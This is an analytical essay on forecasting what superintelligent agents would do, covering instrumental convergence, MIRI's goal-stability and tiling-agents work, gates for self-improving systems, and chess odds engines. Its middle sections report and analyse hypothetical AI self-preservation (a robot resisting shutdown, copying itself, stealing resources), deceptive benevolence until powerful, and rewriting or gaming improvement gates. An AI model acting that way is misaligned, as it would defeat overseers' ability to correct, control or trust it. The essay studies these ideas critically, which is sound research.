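Some early readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought Yudkowsky had made an ordinary thing sound remarkable. One of them, who posted as Nominull, wrote that we know a pinball will end up in the hole, though we may have great trouble calculating how it will bounce off the bumpers, and asked whether gravity is "really such a genius."

Other readers replied that the ball cannot take a detour. If somebody blocks the hole, we expect the ball to come to rest somewhere else, not to roll back up the table and down another way. A driver who finds the road closed may drive away from the airport for a while to reach it by another route, and a chess player may give up a queen to win the game. We can predict where the ball will end up from its tendency to move downwards at each point, but to predict where the driver or the chess player will end up, we need to know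 the goal, because some of their steps lead away from it.

One reader argued that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but your own odds for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to. This is the random-player argument again, and it holds for human forecasters, but a reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict both outcomes without considering goals. Yudkowsky accepted this when he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like moving parts in a machine.

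The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it does respond to obstacles. A reader named Richard wrote that if he set his thermostat to 20°C, he could predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating would go on and off, since that depended on the weather and how many people were in the room. He saw no difference in kind between this and Kasparov or the driver. In each case, something picks whatever action will produce the result under the circumstances, so the actions vary while the result stays the same. He thought control engineers would find nothing strange in this.

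Richard added an everyday example. Several readers of the blog had said they would come to a meeting on a Saturday. He predicted that the meeting had taken place and that most of them had attended, though he did not know where they had started from or how they had travelled.

Another reader objected that Richard was making Yudkowsky's own point. Yudkowsky had contrasted such cases with the way one *ordinarily* predicts things, and most physical systems contain nothing that steers towards a result. Richard replied that the contrast failed even for the planets. Astronomers fit a formula to each orbit and correct it for the pull of other bodies, so they can find a future position without calculating all the earlier ones.

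Richard was right that predicting by goals is ordinary, but a thermostat's actions are hard to foresee for a different reason than Kasparov's. Someone who had tomorrow's weather and the guest list could predict nearly every click of the thermostat. A chess spectator already has all the facts about the position but lacks the skill to find Kasparov's move. Since both results are predictable, predicting the outcome depends on the agent being able to correct for whatever gets in its way, not on it being more intelligent than the forecaster, or intelligent at all.

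An engineer can check whether a thermostat will keep a house warm by looking up the heater's output and calculating how cold a night it can handle. We can't inspect Kasparov that way, and Richard admitted that we know almost nothing about how he wins. Richard's reason for betting on Kasparov was that his "track record demonstrates that he can defeat all ordinary masters of the game". The forecast therefore needs a known goal and either a track record or an understanding of the mechanism.

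A track record is a good guide only while the agent and its opponents stay roughly the same. Kasparov's results against grandmasters justified a bet on him against Mr. G, but they were less helpful when he played Deep Blue. He beat the machine 4–2 in 1996. Its goal was the same in the 1997 rematch, but IBM's engineers had made it stronger, and anyone who bet on Kasparov because of the previous year's result lost.

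## Bostrom's 1998 reply to Vinge: predicting the future from the values of its makers

We can bet on Kasparov because of his track record and trust a thermostat because we can inspect its mechanism, but neither reason applies to a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. In 1998 Nick Bostrom suggested looking at the people who would build it. He was one of the thirteen who accepted Hanson's invitation to comment on Vinge's Singularity, and Yampolskiy later quoted much of his comment, *Singularity and Predictability*.

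Bostrom separated three claims that discussions of the Singularity often combined: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. He thought the third could be false even if the other two were true. If we could know nothing about that world, he wrote, we could not anticipate what our present actions would lead to, so we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. This doesn't refute Vinge, because a discouraging claim may still be true.

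### From the makers' values to an end state

Bostrom reasoned that people will create the superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and so should be able to influence the superintelligences' values. Superintelligences will also have technology advanced enough to make the world conform to their values, so those values will determine what the world looks like. One could therefore argue, he wrote, that a forecaster only has to work out what the creators will value.

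Bostrom listed a few values that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. For each value, some state of the world contains as much of it as possible. He called such a state an attractor, a term for a condition that a system settles into from many starting points. If the makers valued only pleasure, for example, matter throughout the settled part of space would gradually take whatever form produced the most pleasure. He named this idea the track hypothesis because history could start down any of several tracks but would then follow that track to its end.

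This is the outcome claim on the largest possible scale, and it needs the same four conditions as the drive to the airport. The weakest is knowledge of the goal. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He found a machine whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. By 2012 he thought that a machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Its makers might not care about pi and might just have failed to give the machine a better goal. In that case, even perfect knowledge of the makers' values would not reveal the machine's goal.

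Even a correct forecast of this kind might not be very informative. For example, someone who correctly predicted a universe full of pleasure would not know whether it contained any people. Bostrom admitted that it could be hard to work out which physical arrangement would contain the most pleasure, and that we might be unable to imagine what living in it would be like.

### Forecasts that need no goal

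Bostrom's comment also contains a good reply to the only-goals claim. Before he turned to values, he listed some predictions he thought reasonably safe without considering them. One was that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that we have found no alien civilisations because those past their own Singularity are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this explanation because he expected even very strange minds to spread.

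His second example was a world of many competing superintelligences, though he suspected it might not come about. He expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable, just as anyone can predict that two neighbouring shops selling identical bread will charge similar prices, without knowing what either owner wants the money for.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commentators, looked for predictions in what physics rules out. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so we have good reason to think that no machine will ever signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can make perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so Nielsen expected that people could discover further limits on future machines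 without first inventing them. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and its success could be measured objectively. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were not attainable.

Limits of this kind only exclude possibilities, but a useful forecast need not exclude any. In a mailing-list message, *Re: The Singularity* (1998), Hanson answered a correspondent who thought that physical law was all one could safely rely on after a Singularity. He pointed out that giving the right possibilities more probability is enough to make a forecast more accurate. Nielsen similarly used the 1996 American election as his example of a useful prediction. Nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the available information made it very likely.

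The large-scale behaviour of a system is sometimes predictable even when its details are not. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The only way to find out exactly what some of these will do is to run them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld built simpler versions that reproduced the large-scale behaviour and left out the details.

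The only-goals claim is therefore false if taken literally. Its defenders can still reply that these forecasts leave out everything that matters. That is fair for the speed-of-light limit, since a paradise and a wasteland would both obey it. The forecast of an expanding sphere is harder to dismiss because, if it is right, a superintelligence will have a use for the matter around it, including the matter that people live on.

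### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the reasoning behind the sphere. Once a machine can build a probe that copies itself, it needs to launch only one, because the copies can spread further on their own. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for that planet, or computers to plan its affairs. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check that it had made 32, because some small chance of a mistake would always remain. This example assumes that the machine can acquire the equipment without sacrificing anything it cares about.

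*Instrumental convergence* is the general thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Besides resources, Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and having better technology. He credited an earlier version to Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). In a talk on that paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, and it will treat any barriers its designers put up as problems to solve.

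Omohundro extended the argument to rationality. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, and other agents may find ways to take its money. He expected a self-improving machine to find and remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. Bostrom thought an agent had less reason to do this, at least for inconsistent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker may have no reason to work to make all its probabilities consistent.

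Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, turned the idea into mathematics. He represented ignorance of an agent's goals by treating every possible result as equally likely to be the one it values most, and defined power as the range of results it can bring about. Suppose there are three possible results, A, B and C. One door leads to A, and another leads to a free choice among all three. An agent that likes B or C best will take the second door. One that likes A best can get it either way, and we can suppose that it tosses a coin. The chance that an agent with unknown preferences takes the second door is

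2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6.

If a choice strictly adds to the results an agent can bring about, a random agent is always more likely than not to make it. If the choice improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, a random agent is virtually certain to make it. Tarsney derives the value of survival in the same way. A living agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so survival only adds options.

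Real choices, however, usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so a random agent won't necessarily prefer the path with more options. In Tarsney's example, one path gives a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. The other offers a choice between two gambles: a 1/3 chance of A with a 1/2 chance of B, or a 1/6 chance of A with a 2/3 chance of B. The chance of C is always 1/6. The second path has more options, but they are better than the first path only if the agent prefers B to A. If we know nothing about its preferences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either path.

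Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. It is more useful for predicting an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that power would give the agent almost everything its other options offer. Bostrom's sphere has a similar restriction, because he expected unlimited expansion mainly from a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals. He noted that a latecomer might find the accessible resources already taken.

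### Useful does not mean worth any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will therefore pursue these things. The strongest is that agents will pursue these things far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help most people achieve their goals, though few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Other values, such as fairness and the welfare of others, hold them back, and Thorstad argues that other values might hold back an AI too.

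This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from usefulness. It is less reassuring about any particular machine, because a superintelligence that valued only digits of pi would have no such scruples. So whether the strongest claim is true depends largely on the machine's goals, which we were supposed to be able to ignore because of instrumental convergence.

Thorstad also questions the formal arguments, in particular a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered an agent that can enter one of two rooms, where it can still move around, or an off state that it can never leave. If the agent gives the off state a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less, it will switch itself off. But if we shuffle those values among the states, most of the new assignments make the agent stay on, and in this sense most possible goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown.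 Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we learn little about what it will do by shuffling them. Counting the shuffles would give good evidence of what an agent will do if training picked goals more or less at random, but designers try to pick them on purpose.

He illustrates the problem with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single off state. In Dreamland the agent can do things like count sheep, but it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most possible goals favour entering it, which would give us an easy way to make most agents harmless. Someone might object that a sensible agent would see all that sheep-counting as much the same as being off, but they would then be rejecting the count of states that the original argument about shutdown relied on.

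Keeping options open may not require power over people either. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that a superintelligence may tend to preserve its options, but argues that disempowering humans could remove some of those options, for instance by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. So we have some reason to expect capable agents to value survival and resources, but without knowing their goals, we have much less reason to expect them to take everything.

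### What can be predicted and what can be chosen

Even when a convergent forecast is right, it gives us little control. To the extent that we can predict an outcome without knowing a superintelligence's goal, we cannot change that outcome by choosing the goal. For example, if a superintelligence would expand into space whatever its goal, nobody can prevent the expansion by choosing a different goal.

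The goal could still determine what the expansion was for. A machine with the goal of computing digits of pi and one with the goal of creating as many happy people as possible might send out much the same probes at the same speed, but they would fill the universe with very different things. We could therefore both predict and choose what a superintelligence does with its resources, provided that its makers can give it the goal they intend and it keeps that goal.

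If Thorstad is right, designers may have more to choose. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's description of the drives he proposed as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If designers can counteract them by building in something like the scruples that stop people from robbing banks, the machine's restraint would be under their control, so nobody could forecast it without knowing what they had built in.

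Prediction and control are separate abilities. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't prevent it, and a thermostat can control a room's temperature without anyone forecasting it. Someone using the thermostat may not even know in advance which temperature will feel right, but they can turn it up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm. But someone who must choose a single setting in advance that can't be changed later has to foresee what it will lead to.

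The leverage claim therefore needs a reason why nobody could keep adjusting a superintelligence once it was running. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, says that its intellect and technology might make it unstoppably powerful. Omohundro's robot example suggests another reason, that the machine would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. This second reason is a forecast that doesn't depend on knowing the machine's final goal, so anyone who uses it to defend the leverage claim has to give up the only-goals claim.

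Besides the machine's goals, the makers decide beforehand when to start, how many machines to build and what equipment each one can access. Bostrom's own forecast depended on the number of machines, since he expected competing superintelligences to be predictable in ways that a single one might not be. So even if nobody could correct the machine later, setting its goal could at most be the main means of control, not the only one.

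## The self-improving AI whose goal is fixed in advance

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to build a seed AI whose goal would persist through every change it made to itself. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term *Friendly AI* for the project of making machines that help people and do not harm them, however far the machines improve past the human level. He ruled out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such measures would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so safety had to depend on the AI's own goals.

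He illustrated the approach with a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would share that goal and send the cars to whichever side turned out to be safer. Its programmers would not need to know the answer, and the controller would still get it right if they had guessed wrong.

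### A guarantee about the aim

Nine years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) summarised the institute's case in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They conceded that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but hoped to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. Inspecting Deep Blue cannot show that it will beat Kasparov, they wrote, but might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, described the position of Deep Blue's programmers in the same way. They could not foresee its games, but understanding how it searched justified their belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

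This guarantee is weaker than a prediction of the outcome. An inspection would have found Deep Blue searching for wins in 1996, when it lost the match, and again in 1997, when it won. The guarantee shows that the agent has one stable goal and that we know what it is, which are two of the four conditions for predicting an outcome. It doesn't show the other two, that the agent is strong enough to succeed and that its goal covers everything we care about.

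The institute had reason to inspect the program instead of just watching how it behaved, because an AI with a dangerous goal might act benevolently until it was powerful, so that people wouldn't destroy it before it achieved the goal. Inspection also offered some hope of near certainty. The outside world is unpredictable, but a computer chip executes code almost perfectly, so a proof about the code should hold when the code runs.

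Near certainty mattered because of the number of changes. An AI that fails with one tactic can learn from the failure and try another, but a change that damages its goal may also remove its reason to repair the damage. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a self-improving AI might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophe. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

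1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

To keep the total risk to 1%, each change could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred million. No practical amount of testing could establish a risk that low, so the institute turned to mathematical proof.

### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a machine that can rewrite its goal will usually leave it alone. Their example was Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If somebody offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill, he will probably refuse it, because taking it would lead to killing. The same reasoning should apply to most goals a machine could have. The institute therefore saw no need for a separate conscience to restrain the AI. It saw its task as finding, among all possible minds, one that wanted the right things.

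Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what it does. If it were labeled as a headache cure, he might swallow it. Yudkowsky and colleagues included the condition that the AI must correctly predict the results of its own modifications. That is hard when the modification is meant to make the AI smarter, because Vinge's principle then applies to the AI itself.

The story also depends on the goal being explicit and separable from the rest of the mind. In a chess program, one piece of code defines a win and other code searches for ways to reach one, so a programmer can speed up the search without changing the definition. Gandhi's reluctance to kill isn't separate from the rest of his mind in this way. A pill that made him braver might weaken it, even if nobody designed the pill to do that. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that an agent may not fully understand its own goals,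 and such an agent would have trouble checking whether a change preserved them.

Self-modification does not by itself protect a goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for an idealised class of programs that carry a description of their own code and can rewrite it. Any of them can become any other program through some finite series of working steps, and no part of the original is immune to rewriting. An evaluator that approves or rejects each step can keep the program off most of these paths, but the paths still exist, so the goal is only as safe as the procedure for approving changes.

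### Approving a successor without knowing its acts

*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a mind, often one's own future self, whose exact thoughts one can't predict. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player wouldn't keep thinking if it expected its further thoughts to be aimed at losing. But it can't know those thoughts in advance, or it wouldn't need the extra minute.

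Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a mathematical problem in 2013. They called it the problem of *tiling agents*, because a property that each agent passes on to the next repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Their agents act only on proof. Suppose that an agent called Alpha looks after a greenhouse, and that it does something only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called T, that doing it will keep the plants alive. Alpha could build a faster agent, Beta, that follows the same rule and also uses T. Alpha can't list everything Beta will do, so it has to approve Beta by a general argument:

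1. Beta does something only after proving in T that it will keep the plants alive.
2. If T proves that an act will keep the plants alive, then it will.
3. So everything Beta does will keep the plants alive.

Alpha can confirm the first line by reading Beta's code. Although Alpha relies on T for all its own decisions, it accepts only what it can prove in T, so to accept the second line it would have to use T to prove that T is trustworthy.

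In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that this is almost never possible. According to Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves this claim, then the claim is true", T can already prove the claim itself. To see why, take the claim "pouring bleach on the plants will keep them alive", and call it B. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself, so let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then B". The argument then runs:

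1. Assume that T can prove "if T proves B, then B is true".
2. Now reason inside T, and suppose that T proves S. A proof can be checked mechanically, so T also proves that it proves S.
3. S states that B follows if T proves S. T has both parts, so T proves B.
4. By the assumption in line 1, B is true.
5. Lines 2 to 4 show that if T proves S, then B. But that is exactly what S states, so T has now proved S.
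6. Because T has proved S, it can prove that it has done so. Together with S, this gives B.

T has proved that bleach will keep the plants alive, and we assumed only that T could show that its own proofs on the subject are correct. The same argument works for any other act. If T could prove the second line of Alpha's argument for everything Beta might do, it would also prove that everything Beta might do was good for the plants, and its proofs would be worthless. So if T is reliable, Alpha cannot approve Beta, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

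The obstacle would remain even if Beta were no smarter than Alpha, whether Beta were an exact copy or Alpha itself tomorrow. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. Alpha could avoid the problem by checking Beta's proof for each act before Beta performed it, but then Alpha would have to keep up with Beta, which defeats much of the purpose of building a faster agent.

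The problem also affects agents that don't demand proof. Game theorists and computer scientists model agents using logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent when the agents can form sentences that refer to themselves, and it offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version for proofs of limited length to two copies of a program. Each copy searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Because a proof of cooperation would make the copies cooperate, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, even though it can exist only if they do cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.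 Unlike Alpha, they don't need a general assurance that everything they prove is true.

### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to give the first agent stronger axioms. If Alpha uses T plus the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a Beta that uses only T. But Beta can likewise approve only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

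*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests the simpler restriction of letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to accept only the second's judgement that a particular act is justified, a problem the paper can solve. For a machine that rewrites itself, the equivalent might be to put some of its code off limits. A reader commenting on Demski's *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, had a similar idea. The reader thought the obstacle mattered for an AI improving itself all the way to superintelligence, but that a less ambitious system might become very powerful with a fixed top level in its learning algorithm. It would be easier to prove things about such a machine, but the fixed part could never improve.

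Another approach is to stop requiring certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Later work on logical induction, the share-price approach to logical statements that Garrabrant described, supplied some of what was missing. A logical inductor can hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs. However, its early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then, and it lacks a satisfactory way of making decisions.

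*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proved some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected value. These agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. In the easiest version, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one calculation at the start. It never gains by modifying itself, but we learn little about trust from this result, because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do. By Vinge's principle, an agent cannot work this out for a successor smarter than itself.

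In a more realistic version, the agent works out each response when the situation arises, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it this is the second round and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to having pressed green in the other round, pressing green has an expected value of 10p dollars and pressing red 5(1 − p). It will press red whenever p is below one third, even though pressing green twice would pay double, so an agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself.

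Demski and colleagues proved that if there are no such traps, and some other assumptions hold, the agent has no reason to modify itself. It needs to know the rule by which its later self will choose, but not what the choice will be. This is much closer to the trust that Alpha needed. But the agent must also know exactly how valuable the later choice will be, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response and cannot trigger further modifications, which is far less than a million successive changes to a program.

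A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the exact knowledge with estimates whose average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. It keeps the limit on modifications and leaves open what happens when the successor learns its own estimates, as a newly built machine presumably would.

### From proofs to automatic gates

In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant named Jacob disputed that reflection was a well-acknowledged problem in AI. MIRI kept working on it, and its *New report* (2015) announced a paper on Vingean reflection by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI also tried to build this kind of reasoning into HOL, a program that checks proofs, but described the work as "slow going" in a reply to reviewers that Open Philanthropy published.

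*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised two objections. The first, which has become stronger with time, was that AI had recently succeeded by learning from statistics rather than by logic, so agents like Alpha were unlike the systems people were building. The second was that a proof about the outside world is only as good as its assumptions. Alpha can prove that watering will save the plants only by assuming, for example, that its moisture sensor works, and it has no better grounds for that than a statistical agent would. This objection is weaker against a guarantee about the aim, since a proof that Beta follows a certain rule doesn't depend on the sensor.

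By 2026 the practical question concerned language-model systems that write code and propose changes to their own components. An automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second model that reviews the change, accepts or rejects each proposal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else, if the programs can be of any kind. For any such gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then does its job badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way.

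A gate can still keep out every bad change if it accepts only changes that are proved to be improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it will then reject infinitely many good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that the institute's 2010 paper cited as a starting point, works this way. For the Friendly AI programme, rejecting good changes is the right error to make, because it only slows improvement. But speed matters if there are rivals. Vinge had expected competition to favour machines without strict rules, and a developer who requires proof could fall behind one who requires only a good test score.

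Test scores bring a different danger. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the score while making the program worse. Suppose a test has ten tasks and a time limit, and the original program can solve all ten tasks but is too slow to score on any of them. The first update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another, so its score rises from 0 to 1 while the number of tasks it can solve falls from ten to nine. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the program can solve only five tasks. Nobody cheated, and the gate applied its test correctly each time. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

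These results are about performance, but a gate meant to protect a goal faces similar difficulties, and the AI might also rewrite the gate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement process may have different preferences or laxer standards, so any guarantee about the old process must be checked again. The survey describes existing results on goal preservation as conditional and limited to idealised agents. How to apply them to language models that revise themselves many times is still an open question.

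### What a stable goal would be worth

If the programme succeeded completely, the makers of a seed AI could prove that it would keep the goal they gave it. This would establish an important part of the leverage claim, which depends on the goal staying set, but it would not show that setting the goal is the only means of control. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a human, so people might continue to approve changes after the start. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling results will eventually cover *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people modify it or shut it down. If an AI could reliably pass that willingness on to its successors, its makers could fix their mistakes later, and choosing the right goal at the outset would matter much less.

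Without corrigibility, stability makes the choice of goal more dangerous, because it preserves bad goals as well as good ones. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have the same reason to resist a change of goal that Gandhi has to refuse the pill. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They didn't want an AI's values to change at random either, since most random changes would be for the worse. Their tentative solution was to have the AI do what we would tell it to do if we had its knowledge, its speed of thought and its ability to reflect on itself.

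Such a goal might leave out less of what we care about, but it would make the future harder to predict. The makers would know that the AI was trying to follow their improved judgement without knowing what that judgement would be. Somebody who had built a working machine of this kind in 1800 might have been astonished to see it oppose slavery. So the best goal to give a superintelligence may be one that lets its makers predict little about what the world will look like.

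All of this assumes that someone can find the AI's goal and write it down. Deep Blue's programmers could point to the code that defined a win. A language model's developers write the training procedure, but that procedure produces a network of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Unless someone can identify part of that network as the model's goal, an inspector has nothing to certify, and nobody can begin to prove that the goal will survive the next modification.

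## Leela Chess Zero: a superhuman player that starts without a rook

A chess program's goal is easy to identify and stays the same from game to game, and winning is all anybody wants from the program. Three of the four conditions for predicting an outcome therefore hold in almost any game against a computer. The fourth is that the agent is strong enough to succeed from its starting position against its opposition. *Odds games*, in which the stronger player begins with pieces missing, test this condition. At queen odds, for example, the stronger player starts without a queen and the opponent has a full set of pieces.

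### An extra queen and an extra rook

In 2023 the blogger titotal, who had an estimated rating of about 1100, tested how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before an amateur could beat it. With equal armies, the rating gap implied that titotal would win one game in 1.3 million. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports that titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, each side won about half the games. When it gave up a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before drawing one, and needed some thirty more to win one. When it gave up only a knight, Stockfish won every game.

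titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. A full army is worth 39 points and an army without a queen 30, so titotal began with 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, and the lead grows to 50%. Exchanges also leave the program with fewer pieces for setting traps. They bring the game closer to the simple endings that a club player can win unaided, where Vinge's principle no longer applies.

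The point count is a poor guide to the result, though. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but titotal won about 50% of the games with a two-bishop advantage and 2% with a rook advantage. A rook starts in the corner and seldom does much until late in the game, so titotal played the opening on nearly equal terms with Stockfish. By the time the extra rook could move freely, titotal had usually lost most of the lead.

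The value of an advantage also depends on the skill of the player who has it. titotal quoted the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points around the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. He put it at perhaps 600 points for a good club player and 50 for an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost games in which their father, a strong player, started without his queen.

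titotal's target was a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that nobody can expect to win against a superior opponent. titotal's games refute that as a general rule. They are much weaker evidence about how large a handicap skill can overcome, because nobody designed Stockfish to play without a queen.

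### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies, which works well from the normal starting position. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so it has little basis for choosing a move that sets a difficult problem for its opponent.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses randomly, with equal odds for each option, will break even on average against anyone, even a person who always throws rock. Always throwing paper would beat that person every time, but an observant opponent would switch to scissors.

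The same choice comes up in chess. Suppose a program is a rook down, which it scores as −5, and is choosing between two moves. The first offers an exchange and keeps the score at −5 whatever happens. The second retreats a knight. The best reply to the retreat makes the score −6, but the human finds it only half the time, and any other reply improves the score to −2. A program that assumes the best reply compares −5 with −6 and offers the exchange. A program that allows for human error compares −5 with

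½ × (−6) + ½ × (−2) = −4

and retreats the knight.

The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero first produced this kind of play with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume weaker replies. But their ordinary networks had trained on games that began with all the pieces. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that a network playing without its bishops seemed to play as if it still had them, and neglected the weaknesses their absence left in its pawn structure. The developers therefore trained special networks. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players.

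The resulting bots aim for unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with, and often retreat a piece to a worse square to avoid an exchange. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argued that avoiding equal exchanges makes sense against engines too, since it is better to be behind nine to eight than five to four. titotal uses the same arithmetic from the point of view of the player with more material.

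More calculation can make such a program worse. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested a Leela bot at queen odds against a fixed opponent, varying how many positions it explored before each move. With the ordinary search, its results improved up to about 800 positions and then declined. A deeper search finds the opponent's best answers to the program's traps, so the program stops setting them and plays more like a normal engine.

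Joshi's remedy was to limit how well the program searches on the opponent's behalf. Suppose that the first ten times the program examines a position, it tries one reply six times and a worse reply four times. After that, it keeps choosing between them in the same ratio, however bad the second reply turns out to be. The program still searches its own moves fully, so it can look further ahead while modelling an opponent who makes mistakes.

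| Positions explored per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible imagined opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The two versions had the same goal and the same handicap, and each searched 20,000 positions, but the one that modelled its opponent more accurately won more than three times as often. Joshi reported that the new search also raised the bots' ratings against people online by about 150 points.

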